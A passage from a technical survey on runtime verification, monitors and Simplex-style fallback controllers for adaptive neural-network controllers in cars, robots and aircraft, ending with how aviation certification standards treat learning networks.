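*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (Wei and Liu, 2021) gives verification times for a network whose weights change at every step. The network predicts a person's next three velocities from the last three, and the predicted velocities and accelerations must stay within set limits. It has four layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer.

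An ordinary check splits the input region into branches, because interval bounds are tighter on small regions. In Wei and Liu's illustration, the output must lie between −2 and 12. The bounds for the whole region are 0 and 13, which proves nothing, but the two halves give 2 to 10 and 0 to 5, and both pass. Most of the computing time goes into this repeated splitting. Wei and Liu reduce it in three ways:

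- They keep the old branches after an update.
- They compute bounds for a small range around each weight, so that the result holds until a weight leaves its range.
- If only the last layer changes, they reuse the stored bounds for the earlier layers.

| Layers that change | Method | Average time per update | Share of input region verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | full check | 11.55 s | 93.7% |
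| All | old branches | 3.90 s | 93.7% |
| All | old branches, weight ranges | 0.43 s | 93.1% |
| Last only | full check | 11.40 s | 94.4% |
| Last only | all three savings | 0.12 s | 93.7% |

On an image classifier, the first two savings cut the average from 74.8 to 7.8 seconds.

These averages include long pauses. The check takes almost no time while every weight stays in its range, but once a weight leaves its range, the bounds must be recomputed. Wei and Liu write that computing bounds for weight ranges takes no longer than computing ordinary bounds, so each pause would last about 3.9 seconds. An average of 0.43 seconds then implies one such pause about every nine updates.

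To avoid the pauses, Wei and Liu suggest computing the next set of bounds in the background while the present set still holds. If the computation takes a time T and the weights need at least a time D to leave their ranges, each set is usable for D − T. The number of background processes needed is therefore T/(D − T), rounded up. With T = 4 seconds, four processes are enough if D is 5 seconds, and one if D is 12. If D is shorter than T, no number of processes helps. (The formula that Wei and Liu print requires more processes the longer the ranges last, which must be a mistake.)

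The last column of the table shows that for 6 or 7 per cent of the input region, the check neither proved the property nor found a violation. Wei and Liu require the property to hold at every step before anything uses the network's output. If it does not, they would stop and repair the network. A monitor could be less strict and switch to the fallback controller only when the current input falls in an unverified branch.

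### Newer work on incremental verification

Verifiers that aim for exact answers work through a tree of cases, in which each branch assumes a particular neuron is on or off. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes how Ugare and colleagues use the finished tree from an old network to decide which cases to explore in a similar new one. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) also reuses the old tree, and if the old network had a counterexample, the search starts there. The time saved depends on how much the weights have changed.

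How much of an old proof can be reused also depends on how the weights changed. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses proofs for compressed networks. Rounding the weights to fewer digits preserves most of the on/off pattern, which keeps many parts of the old proof valid. Deleting weights disturbs the pattern more, so the search takes more computation. According to the paper, overall performance may be unsatisfactory, largely because the method uses a conventional solver.

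Two papers from 2026 reuse results between related questions about one unchanged network, with modest gains. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) stores combinations of on/off states that cannot occur together, which makes verification up to 1.9 times as fast. After an update, a verifier could not reuse this list without rechecking it, because the new weights may allow a combination that the old ones ruled out.

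Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, examined networks with seven layers of 200 neurons. Their method stores a box of values at an intermediate layer for which the property is proven to hold. If a new question produces only values inside that box, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. A box stored after the third layer saves 4/7 of the work for each match. If 80 per cent of questions match, the total saving is 46 per cent, minus the time spent making and searching the boxes. If only 10 per cent match, the saving is 6 per cent, and an overhead of 10 per cent would make reuse slower than starting afresh. They observed such slowdowns. Their tool predicts whether boxes will help before using them, and was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier reuse method.

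Wei and Liu's gains were much larger, about 27-fold and 94-fold, probably in large part because their network changed so little, with no weight moving by more than about 0.0005 per update.

When a check fails, engineers have to repair the network and check it again. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) automates this loop. A verifier finds the regions where the controller fails, a repair method corrects them, and the two steps repeat until the verifier can certify the controller. One existing repair method changed the controller's behaviour less than the others by adding a patch network, but the verifier could not certify the result because it did not support the patched design.

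### Certifying the weights in advance

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do the slow step, calculating the region of permitted weights, before the updates. This took 12.9 seconds for a small classifier of handwritten digits with two convolutional layers of eight channels and one further layer. Each later update needs only clipping, which takes two comparisons per weight.

The region can block a change that the network needs, as it did in the earlier one-neuron example. In one test, a network confined to an ordinary region reached only 20 per cent accuracy on a second task. Accuracy rose to 73 per cent when the researchers used some data from that task beforehand to shape the region. Engineers cannot collect such data in advance for damage they do not foresee. In deep networks, the bounds also become so loose that the early layers can end up practically frozen.

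*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies the same idea to networks that choose actions. In one test, an agent learns to cross a small grid without falling into holes, and then the holes move and the network has to learn the new layout. The researchers list every square next to an old hole and the safe moves from it. If two moves are safe, they require the network to give them a combined probability above 2/3. At least one safe move then has a probability above 1/3, and the unsafe moves together have less than 1/3, so the most likely move is safe. The method finds a region of weights in which such a condition holds for every listed square, and clips each update to keep the weights inside that region.

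After learning the new layout without this restriction, the network chose a safe move in 88 per cent of the listed squares on the old layout. Only one run in ten on the old layout avoided the holes, and none reached the goal. With the restriction, the network still learned the new layout and chose a safe move in every listed square on the old one. All runs on the old layout avoided the holes, and 90 per cent reached the goal. On a larger 8 × 8 grid, the network with the restriction succeeded on the new layout in 88 per cent of runs, compared with 100 per cent without it.

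The guarantee covers the old holes but not the new ones. For a damaged aircraft, it would prove only that the network could still fly the aircraft safely if the aircraft were undamaged. The method also requires a finite list of situations, but an aircraft's speed and attitude vary continuously.

### Tens of updates per second

A network that updates its weights 20 times a second leaves 50 milliseconds for each check. The F-15's network updated every 12.5 milliseconds. Wei and Liu's checks took 0.43 seconds on average, about nine times too long for the first rate and 35 times too long for the second. Their checks after changes to the last layer took 0.12 seconds, about 2.4 and 10 times too long. Faster computers could close the smaller gaps, but the pauses are harder to remove. At the F-15's rate, the network would update 312 times during one 3.9-second pause. Background processes could cover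 the pause only if the weight ranges allowed for more than 312 updates. Wei and Liu's ranges allowed for five updates of the largest size, and ranges some 60 times wider would probably make the bounds too loose to prove anything.

Checking before every update is feasible at these rates in a few cases, such as when the network is very small. The F-15's pitch network had seven weights, so if the inputs have known limits, seven multiplications give its largest possible output. But this check only bounds the output, and pilot B's oscillation occurred while every weight was within its limits. Clipping the weights to a region certified in advance is also fast enough, if engineers can find a region that leaves the network room to adapt.

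A third possibility is to check only the inputs the machine could reach before the next update. Wei and Liu's 250 branches took 3.9 seconds, or about 16 milliseconds each, so three would fit into 50 milliseconds. The monitor in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* similarly predicts the region the system may enter next, and verifies only there that a learned safety certificate (a function meant to prove the controller correct) is still valid. The monitor does not need access to the controller, so it can still run this check after the controller's weights change.

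For updates that engineers install once a week, even the full 11.55 seconds is no obstacle.

### Boxes around neuron values

Cheng and Yan's proof covers only images that produce values within recorded limits at the end of the convolutional layers. During driving, they recorded every image whose values fell outside these limits and widened the limits for the next verification. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) uses such limits in a monitor that needs no proof.

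One monitoring method runs a trained image classifier on its training data and records the neuron values in a layer near the output. For each class, it clusters the records from correctly classified images and finds the smallest box that contains each cluster. When the network later classifies a new image, the monitor checks whether the neuron values in that layer lie in one of the boxes for the predicted class, and rejects the classification if they don't. The check takes at most two comparisons per neuron for each box, so it adds very little to the running time.

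In the paper's small example, the layer has two neurons, and four training inputs of one class produce the values (0.3, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.4, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box therefore extends from 0.3 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. A new input with values (0.45, 0.50) passes, and one with (0.45, 0.60) does not.

The monitor never rejects an input used to build it, but it misses an unfamiliar input whose values happen to fall inside a box.

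### Rebuilding the boxes after retraining

Retraining can invalidate every box even if the network's behaviour stays the same. Suppose retraining doubles all the weights leading into the two neurons and halves those leading out. If each neuron outputs the larger of its weighted sum and zero, the neurons' values double and the network's final output is unchanged. The four training inputs now produce values from 0.6 to 1.04 and from 0.9 to 1.02, all outside the old box, so the monitor rejects all four inputs. If retraining instead halves the values, an unfamiliar input that used to produce (0.8, 0.98) now produces (0.4, 0.49), and the monitor accepts it.

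Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2020), in *Into the Unknown*, therefore rebuild the monitor whenever they retrain the network. They also replace the yes-or-no test with a distance. For each neuron, the monitor divides the difference between the value and the cluster's centre by half the width of the box. The largest result is the distance. In the example, the centre is (0.4, 0.48) and the half-widths are 0.11 and 0.03. The values (0.46, 0.54) both differ from the centre by 0.06, which gives results of 0.55 and 2, so the distance is 2. The monitor initially flags any distance above 1. It can therefore flag its own training data, such as the point (0.52, 0.48), which has a distance of 1.09.

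A person then supplies the correct class for each flagged image. The program retrains the network if the network's precision falls below 95 per cent of its original value, or once the program has collected enough examples of a new class (5 per cent of the average class size, or 300 images if the original classes have 6,000 each). If fewer than nine out of ten of the monitor's warnings are correct, the program adjusts the monitor's thresholds. These statistics use only flagged images, so they do not show how many unfamiliar images the monitor missed.

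Both papers tested their monitors on image classifiers, not controllers. A controller usually outputs a continuous command, so the designer would have to draw boxes for ranges of commands instead of classes. No person could supply the correct command many times a second. Lukina and colleagues also note that adapting the monitor or retraining the network takes significant time, and that time-critical systems would have to postpone such updates.

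Software could rebuild the boxes automatically by running stored data through the new network. If there were 10,000 stored inputs and each took 0.1 milliseconds (invented figures), this would take one second. That is acceptable for a weekly update but 20 times too slow for a network that learns 20 times a second. After damage, the new boxes, like the F-15's novelty detector, could also flag the data that the network needs to learn from.

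## A fixed backup controller for a network that retrains in operation

Engineers don't have time to verify each version of a network that changes many times a second. In the Simplex architecture, they verify everything except the network. An untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the machine. A monitor checks its commands and switches to a simpler, verified fallback controller before it is too late for that controller to keep the machine safe.

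According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used the Simplex architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while a system was running. The aerospace companies Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin developed a similar idea for advanced flight control and called it run-time assurance (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems*, 2013). The backup controller doesn't have to do everything the network does, and in a car it may only have to stop the vehicle.

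### The recoverable set

Let f(s, a) be the state that the machine reaches after one control period if it starts in state s and receives command a. Let β(s) be the fallback's command in state s. The recoverable set R is the largest set of states such that:

- no state in R is unsafe;
- if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

The monitor passes the network's command a if f(s, a) is in R. Otherwise it sends β(s).

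To prove safety, suppose the machine is in R now. If the monitor passes the network's command, the next state is in R because the monitor has just checked that it is. If the monitor switches to the backup controller, the next state is in R because of the second property. The machine therefore never leaves R, whatever the network commands.

For some simple machines, engineers can write R as a formula. For others, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the state in question. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) uses a simulation with a fixed number of steps. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) points out that if the fallback is to brake, the simulation must look further ahead than the time the machine needs to stop. A car that travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds to stop.

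### The rule for a braking car

If a car travels at speed v towards an obstacle a distance d ahead, and the backup controller brakes with deceleration b, the car needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. Its state is therefore recoverable if v²/(2b) ≤ d.

The monitor can act only once per control period T, so it has to consider where the car will be at the end of the period. If the network can brake or coast but not accelerate, coasting is the worst case. The speed is then still v and the remaining distance is d − vT. The network may keep control if

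v²/2b + vT ≤ d

(If the network can also accelerate, at up to A, the condition becomes (v + AT)²/2b + vT + AT²/2 ≤ d.)

The car in the first braking example starts 40 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and a fault makes its network brake at only 2 m/s². With b = 8 and T = 0.1 s, the left side starts at 25 + 2 = 27 m, which is less than 40 m, so the network keeps control. After 1.0 s the car is 21 m away and moving at 18 m/s. The left side is now 20.25 + 1.8 = 22.05 m, which is more than 21 m, so the monitor switches to the fallback. The fallback needs 20.25 m to stop, and the car comes to rest 0.75 m from the obstacle.

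The rule uses the speed, the distance, the braking strength and the control period, but not the network's weights. The network can therefore retrain any number of times without affecting the proof or slowing the check.

### Retraining while the fallback is in control

In the original Simplex design, the fallback stays in control after a switch, or until someone re-enables the other controller by hand. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, added a way to correct the network and return control to it:

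1. At each step the network proposes a command, and the monitor predicts the next state. If that state would be outside the recoverable set, the fallback takes over.
2. While the fallback runs the machine, the network goes on proposing commands, which the machine does not carry out. A simulation shows where each one would have led.
3. A command that would have left the recoverable set receives a large penalty, and any other command receives a score for performance. The software stores the result with earlier examples and updates the weights by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring commands more likely.
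4. The network regains control when a simulation shows that it would not trigger another switch within a set number of steps. In a simpler version, it regains control when the machine is far enough from the switching boundary.

The network's weights change only while the fallback is in control, so the machine is always controlled by either a verified controller or a temporarily frozen network. The safety proof would hold even if the network learned while in control, as the F-15's network did.

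The penalty in step 3 was essential in tests on a simulated pole balanced on a cart. Phan and colleagues also tried replacing each unrecoverable command in the training examples with the fallback's command, but networks trained this way still produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. Networks trained with penalties produced none. A network has little chance to learn to avoid its own bad commands if the training examples never include them.

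### The rover

The main test used a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The rover was 0.2 m across, had 32 distance sensors, and could travel at 0.8 m/s and brake at 1.6 m/s². Its backup controller braked to a stop, then moved in a randomly chosen safe direction.

At top speed the rover needs 0.2 m to stop. Phan and colleagues added a safety distance of 0.2 m, and 0.01 m for any part of an obstacle that sticks out between two sensors' lines of sight. At that speed, the state is therefore recoverable if the nearest sensor reading is at least 0.41 m. The network did not regain control until the reading was at least 0.81 m. The extra 0.4 m is the distance the rover covers in five control steps at top speed, and it prevents rapid switching between the two controllers.

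The researchers ran the whole system from 10,000 random starting positions. The fallback took over in 456 runs and was in control for 70,974 steps, with one update to the network at each step. They then tested different versions of the network without the fallback, each from the same 1,000 starting positions:

| Training | Unrecoverable command | Ran out of time | Reached target |
|---|---|---|---|
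| Initial training only | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 online updates | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 online updates | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 online updates | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| 3 million more steps of initial training | 78 | 43 | 879 |

Online retraining improved the network far more than extra initial training did, probably because it concentrated on situations near the switching boundary, where the network made its mistakes. The improvement was less steady than Phan and colleagues suggest. After 20,000 and 50,000 updates, the network timed out in more runs than it had before retraining, and after 20,000 its average score was also lower. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning this one layout. The final network still gave an unrecoverable command in 8 runs, so the rover still needs the monitor.

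### An artificial pancreas

Another test system delivered insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fallback turns the pump off, since the controller cannot remove insulin already delivered. The monitor therefore has to reject an excessive dose before the pump delivers it.

Phan and colleagues deliberately trained the network too little. It triggered the fallback in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. Without the fallback, the original network gave an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 test runs, and the retrained one in none. (The paper reports only 61 updates, which is hard to reconcile with 250 runs that should each have produced at least one.)

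A proof that the machine stays in the recoverable set covers only the dangers that the designer included in the set's definition. The patient's blood glucose should stay between 4 and 11 mmol/L, but the recoverable set accounts only for the lower limit. Turning off the pump protects against low glucose but lets high glucose rise further.

Retraining helps less when the network has less left to learn. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) applied the method to a small power grid, and in one configuration the retrained controller performed only slightly better than the original.

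### Changing the command instead of switching

A safety filter replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. In the braking example, the network's command is 2 m/s² when the car is 21 m from the obstacle at 18 m/s. The filter raises this to about 4.6 m/s², just enough to keep the next state recoverable. The car is then on the boundary of the recoverable set, so the filter must command the full 8 m/s² until the car stops, right at the obstacle. The Simplex switch stopped the car 0.75 m earlier. The filter interferes less at first but leaves no margin unless the designer adds one.

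Small changes near the boundary can also turn a filter's correction on and off rapidly, which wears out actuators. Many filters solve an optimisation problem at every step, and the solver may not find an answer in time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) raises both objections.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoided the optimisation by blending two commands:

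command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. The software predicted how close the aircraft would come to a limit if it began this turn immediately. The share λ was near 0 when the predicted margin was large and rose to 1 as it disappeared.

In September 2024 the team tested the filter on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for research, at Edwards Air Force Base. A human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. The filter completed all 14 test points over five flights, and the aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and out of the forbidden airspace. The measured acceleration exceeded its limits by fractions of a g. The software only clamped the commanded acceleration to between 0.2 and 4 g, and the aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the simple model predicted. The aircraft also bounced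 gently up and down while the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, because control kept shifting between the pilot and the backup.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof assumes a correct model, sound measurements, a switch that acts in time and a working backup controller. Any of these assumptions can fail, although none of them concerns the network.

The overshoot on the F-16 came from the model. It was harmless because the model was only slightly wrong and the limits were conservative.

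Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers have access to the machine's full state. If the car's speedometer reads 19 m/s when the true speed is 20 m/s, the monitor calculates a stopping distance that is 2.4 m too short. This error exceeds the 2 m that the rule allows for one control period, so the monitor could switch too late.

The check must also finish within the control period. Jäger and colleagues calculated most of their fallback's recoverable region in advance, so their monitor decided in 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, which is less than a tenth of the control period. A monitor that calculates the whole region during operation may not finish in time.

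The fallback and the monitor must keep running when the network's software fails. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design does not protect against an operating-system fault that crashes the fallback or the monitor. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a shared power supply, memory or estimate of the machine's state can disable the network and its safeguard together. NASA avoided part of this risk on the F-15 by running the limiter in separate flight computers.

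Certification then depends mainly on evidence about the vehicle. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) lists the evidence needed to support the equations of a neural controller's safety filter, including reviewed models of the vehicle, limits on disturbances, and documented delays.

### When the machine is damaged

The most serious objection to this design is that damage to the machine can make the model wrong and the backup controller inadequate at the same time. Adaptive networks are most useful on damaged machines.

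Suppose the car's brakes work at half strength, as in the earlier example. The fallback then needs 50 m to stop the car, so with 40 m left the car is already outside the true recoverable set. A network that has adapted to the damage and commands 10 m/s² can still stop it. The result depends on what the monitor knows:

| Monitor's value for the brakes | Switches to fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|
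| 8 m/s² (out of date) | after 3.5 s, 0.6 m from the obstacle | hits at 1.1 m/s |
| 4 m/s² (correct) | at once | hits at 8.9 m/s |
| No monitor | never | stops at the obstacle |

The monitor with the correct value causes the worse crash because the switching rule gives control to the fallback even though the monitor has detected that the fallback can't stop the car. The proof doesn't cover a machine that is already outside the recoverable set.

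The designer could add an exception that leaves the network in control when the fallback is bound to fail. In this example, that would save the car. But the monitor would need some evidence that the network could do better, and the purpose of Simplex was to avoid relying on the network. An adaptive controller is also hardest to predict after damage. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), a review, lists unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions among the problems that NASA's F-15 programme revealed.

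### Designing for the worst damage

One option is to calculate the recoverable set for the worst damage the machine might suffer. If the designer assumes half-strength brakes from the start, the rule requires 52 m at 20 m/s instead of 27 m. The fallback can then stop the car whether or not the brakes are damaged.

Allowing for weakened brakes restricts the undamaged car. The fallback would take over every time a sound network planned to brake comfortably at 5 m/s², starting 40 m from an obstacle. If the designer allows for brakes at a quarter of their strength, the takeover distance rises to 102 m, and no distance is enough if the brakes might fail completely. Clark and colleagues require the monitor's boundary to cover every known failure mode and also to leave an adaptive controller enough room to adapt. In the braking example, covering more severe failures can quickly leave too little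 room.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that, with a suitably designed filter, the machine stays in its original safe set if actuator errors are small enough. With larger errors, the machine is guaranteed to stay only within a somewhat larger set, so it may cross the original boundary by a bounded amount. A designer can compensate by moving the boundary inwards, but only if the largest error is known in advance.

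### Estimating the set again after damage

The monitor can instead update its model during operation, which for the car means measuring the brakes. If it waits until the car has to brake for the obstacle, the car is already outside the recoverable set. A brief test while cruising would reveal the fault earlier. Commanding a deceleration of 1 m/s² for half a second should slow the car by 0.5 m/s, so a drop of only 0.25 m/s would mean that the brakes are at half strength. The monitor could then switch to the fallback at 52 m. It would still miss damage that occurs after the last test.

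A faulty sensor does less harm here than it did to the adaptive network in the first braking example. If the sensor reports half the true deceleration, the monitor underestimates how well the car can brake and intervenes too early, causing a false alarm but not a crash. This holds only if the monitor's estimate changes the recoverable set and not the fallback's commands. Otherwise, a car with working brakes could skid, as in the first example.

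Two related projects recalculate both the set and the fallback. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024), Cao, Mao and colleagues trained a network to walk a four-legged robot in simulation, then let it continue learning on the real robot. A fallback based on a physical model took over whenever an energy-like measure of the robot's state reached 0.65, where 1 was the safety limit, and kept control for at least ten steps. The software recalculated the fallback from the latest measurements, usually in 0.01 to 0.04 seconds.

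The network from the simulator broke the safety limits on the real robot when it ran without the fallback, but the robot stayed within them from the first 15-second run when the fallback was on. After 20 runs, or five minutes of learning, the robot also walked safely with the fallback switched off. Cao and colleagues replaced the network's unsafe commands in the training data with the fallback's. A similar method failed for Phan and colleagues. This one may have worked because the scoring also penalised movement towards the safety limit, and because the network had trained thoroughly in simulation.

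In *Real-DRL*, Mao, Cai and Sha (2025) argue that a fallback with a fixed model is unreliable when the machine differs greatly from that model. They compared several designs on a simulated four-legged robot crossing uneven ground with unexpected ice. The robot hit an obstacle with the Neural Simplex design and fell with another form of run-time assurance. It finished in 55.5 seconds with the recalculated fallback alone, and in 45.3 seconds with that fallback and a learning network together. The paper reports only one outcome for each design, so the comparison shows that a fixed fallback can fail on such ground but not how often.

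Mao and colleagues tested a real robot by dropping a load of about 4 pounds on its back, kicking it, pushing it sideways and adding disturbances to the network's commands, and it stayed safe. These tests are closer to damage than a change of terrain is, but all the motors still worked. A weak motor changes the effect of every command, and the safety proof requires the difference between model and robot to stay within a bound that the designer chooses beforehand. Mao and colleagues add a method that estimates this difference during operation and compensates for it. The compensation has to come from the same motors, so it can't help if the damaged one is already at full output.

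### Choosing among fallbacks

If one fallback can't cope with the damage, another might. Jäger and colleagues let their monitor choose among several verified fallbacks. For each fallback, they calculate safe regions in advance for different conditions, and the monitor combines the regions that currently apply. In tests on a real wheeled robot, the system protected against errors by a network trained to follow a path by imitating examples.

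The same approach could include a fallback for a jammed control surface or weak brakes. Engineers would have to foresee each kind of damage, and the monitor, like the F-15's floating limiter, would need information about which kind had occurred.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design that doesn't require a verified fallback. A monitor checks the controllers' commands during operation, so even the fallback can be a neural network. In simulations of groups of F-16s, the design provably prevented collisions although the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The fallback could therefore be one that adapts to damage. But the check needs a model of the aircraft, and that model may be wrong after damage.

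A switch has protected real four-legged robots while their networks learned, and a safety filter has protected an F-16 in flight from a human pilot's commands. Neither set of tests included a failed motor or a jammed control surface.

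## How aviation rules treat frozen and learning networks

Research aircraft such as the F-15 fly under special precautions, with test pilots who know what the software might do, but an aircraft that carries passengers needs a certificate from a regulator. Engineers can give the regulator a finished frozen network to examine. They can't do this with an adaptive network, because the weights it will use in an emergency do not exist yet. The American and European regulators are working on rules for frozen networks and have put off those for adaptive ones.

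### Software that engineers can test before it flies

RTCA, a private association of aviation organisations, maintains DO-178, the main standard for airborne software. Version B appeared in 1992 and version C in 2011. Engineers assign the software a level that reflects the worst effect a fault could have, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). They write requirements, derive the code from them, and show by review, analysis and testing that the code meets them. Higher levels require more evidence. The FAA accepts other ways of showing that software is safe, but Jacklin notes that nobody has defined any, so developers generally treat DO-178B as compulsory.

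The approach assumes that correct behaviour can be "specified, predicted, and verified" before operation (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016, *Verification of Adaptive Systems*). The FAA sponsored this report from NASA and the aerospace company Honeywell but did not adopt it as policy.

Even a frozen network does not fully fit this assumption, because engineers cannot trace its weights back to requirements. The FAA therefore considers its existing software guidance inadequate for frozen networks, although it expects the underlying regulations to be adequate. Those regulations require only that a system perform its intended function without unacceptable hazards.

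Testers also can't predict the right output for each test of an adaptive network, because it depends on weights that the network has not yet learned. Wilkinson and colleagues add that weights are real numbers, so even a narrow permitted range contains infinitely many values. Sampling the range doesn't help much. The F-15's three networks had 23 weights in all, and trying every combination of five values per weight would take about 10¹⁶ runs, or about 380,000 years at a thousand simulated runs a second.

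Civil aviation already uses a limited form of adaptation called gain scheduling. Engineers design a fixed controller for each of many flight conditions, and the flight computer selects one based on factors such as speed and altitude. Engineers can test each controller in the conditions it was designed for. Gain scheduling works only for conditions they have foreseen, which excludes most kinds of damage.

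### Jacklin's gaps

In 2008 Jacklin reviewed 25 items that developers provide under DO-178B. He judged 19 of them no harder in principle to produce for adaptive software. The other six were the performance requirements, software requirements, verification plan, test cases, overall certification plan, and software development records.

The requirements are hard to write because engineers lack measures of how well an adaptive controller performs. Stability margins strictly apply only to fixed controllers. The verification plan needs a reliable way to show that the network learns the right thing fast enough, and Jacklin found none. The development records tend to be incomplete because researchers often adjust a learning controller in simulation until it works, without documenting failed attempts.

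Jacklin also points out that redundancy is harder to use with adaptive controllers. DO-178B recommends that critical software include two versions that calculate the same result by different methods. If two fixed controllers disagree, one of them is probably faulty. But two healthy adaptive controllers may adapt differently before reaching the same result, and a monitor that compares them would raise false alarms when they disagree.

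He sees two ways forward. One is to demand less of the adaptive controller, so that engineers can write specific requirements and test them. The other is to add tools that assess the controller in flight, such as the Confidence Tool.

### Is adaptive software unpredictable?

The engineer Santhanam argued in 2005 that adaptive software is deterministic because it always behaves the same way when given the same inputs and starting state. On this view, developers can satisfy DO-178B with the methods they already use.

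An adaptive network gives the same output for the same inputs, but those inputs include everything it has received since learning began. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and each update adds a tenth of the current error. After errors of 1, 1 and 1 the weight is 0.3, and after errors of 1, 0 and 0 it is 0.1. If the next input is 10, the output is 3 in the first case and 1 in the second. Engineers can reproduce either result exactly, but only by replaying the whole history. For a frozen network without internal memory, they need only the current input. The F-15's network updated its weights 80 times a second, so one hour of flight contains 288,000 updates.

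Jacklin and colleagues accept Santhanam's point about determinism but reply that the real difficulty is proving that learning is stable, repeatable and fast enough. They add that it is unrealistic to assume the same starting state, because a pilot may switch learning on, or the computer may restart, mid-flight. In a later reply, Jacklin says that developers can write all the documents DO-178B asks for, but the standard has no measure of whether a plan for testing a learning system is good enough. The FAA and the engineers it authorises to review the software have to decide, and they had no earlier approval to compare the plan with.

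Determinism does help after an incident. With a full recording of the inputs, investigators can reconstruct the weights at any moment.

### Five objectives for adaptive systems

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that testing the software cannot be enough. Engineers should first decide what the whole aircraft system must guarantee, then restrict the learning so that they can prove the guarantee mathematically. DO-178C makes this easier than DO-178B because its supplements give credit for formal proof and for analysis of models. The researchers studied one adaptive flight controller and derived five safety objectives, which the F-15's experience puts to the test:

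| Objective | Proposed methods | Experience on the F-15 |
|---|---|---|
| Show during development that learning is stable and settles | Lyapunov proofs, stated assumptions, a maximum settling time | The size of the errors that the proof allows depends on damage nobody has seen |
| Check in flight that this remains true | Limits on weights and inputs, stability monitors, the Confidence Tool | One pilot met an oscillation while every weight was within its limits |
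| Let the network control the aircraft only when appropriate | Rules for engaging and disengaging it | The floating limiter sometimes disengaged a healthy network |
| Avoid a jolt when the network engages or disengages | Gradual transfer of control, learning before it takes over | Jolts were mild in flight, but NASA ruled out larger jams as too violent |
| Prevent learning from noise | A dead zone for small errors | Some yaw weights still grew, and the dead zone hid the oscillation from the network |

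The F-15 team used many of these methods a decade earlier, and each left a problem unsolved. Meeting the objectives therefore takes more than including the listed methods, though this does not make the objectives wrong.

Run-time monitors are a formal part of this scheme. The requirements must state the assumptions behind the stability proof, and a monitor must detect when one of those assumptions fails, when learning becomes unstable, or when the software uses too much computing time. The requirements must also specify what the system does after an alarm.

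Wilkinson and colleagues believe this approach fits within existing regulations, but they admit some of the necessary techniques did not exist. In ordinary testing, one test can stand for a whole class of inputs that the program treats alike. Nobody knew how to divide the possible weights into such classes, or how to measure what share of them the tests had covered. The researchers also ran out of resources before working through all the objectives of DO-178C.

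### Moving part of certification to run time

Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, proposed a larger change. Standards such as DO-178B prescribe evidence but leave unstated much of the argument that connects it to safety. Rushby would have developers write an assurance case, which sets out the safety claims, the evidence, and the argument that links them. The argument can take the form of a theorem:

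A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

If the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, the system S provably meets the requirement R. For the braking car, R is "the car stops before the obstacle", and one assumption is that the brakes can decelerate the car at 8 m/s². The developer verifies the proof before the system enters service, and a monitor checks the assumptions during operation. The monitor's evidence then forms part of the case for certification.

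Some assumptions are hard for a monitor to check. In August 2005 a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, made a series of wild movements after a unit that measures the aircraft's motion restarted. The restart software assumed that at most one of the unit's accelerometers was faulty, but two were. Rushby notes that a monitor could not have checked this assumption directly, because it is not always possible to tell which components have failed.

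Monitors also cannot check a requirement that has no deadline. A monitor can never find "the network will eventually adapt" to be false, because the network might still adapt later, but it can check "the tracking error will fall below 0.5 within five seconds of the damage". Rushby's example is an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005 because commands to pump fuel between tanks never reached the pumps. A monitor could have enforced a rule that the pumps must run at least once an hour. For adaptive networks, someone therefore has to set a time limit for learning.

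A monitor's response can be worse than the fault it is meant to catch. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were recovering from a violent upset when their displays went blank. The display system had received a correct roll rate reading of more than 40 degrees per second, but its fixed range check treated the reading as implausible and the system reset itself. The check failed when the aircraft was outside normal flight, which is also when an adaptive network would have to adapt the most.

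Rushby does not want run-time checks to replace verification before service. A regulator would still have to approve the monitor and its response in advance.

### The FAA's position

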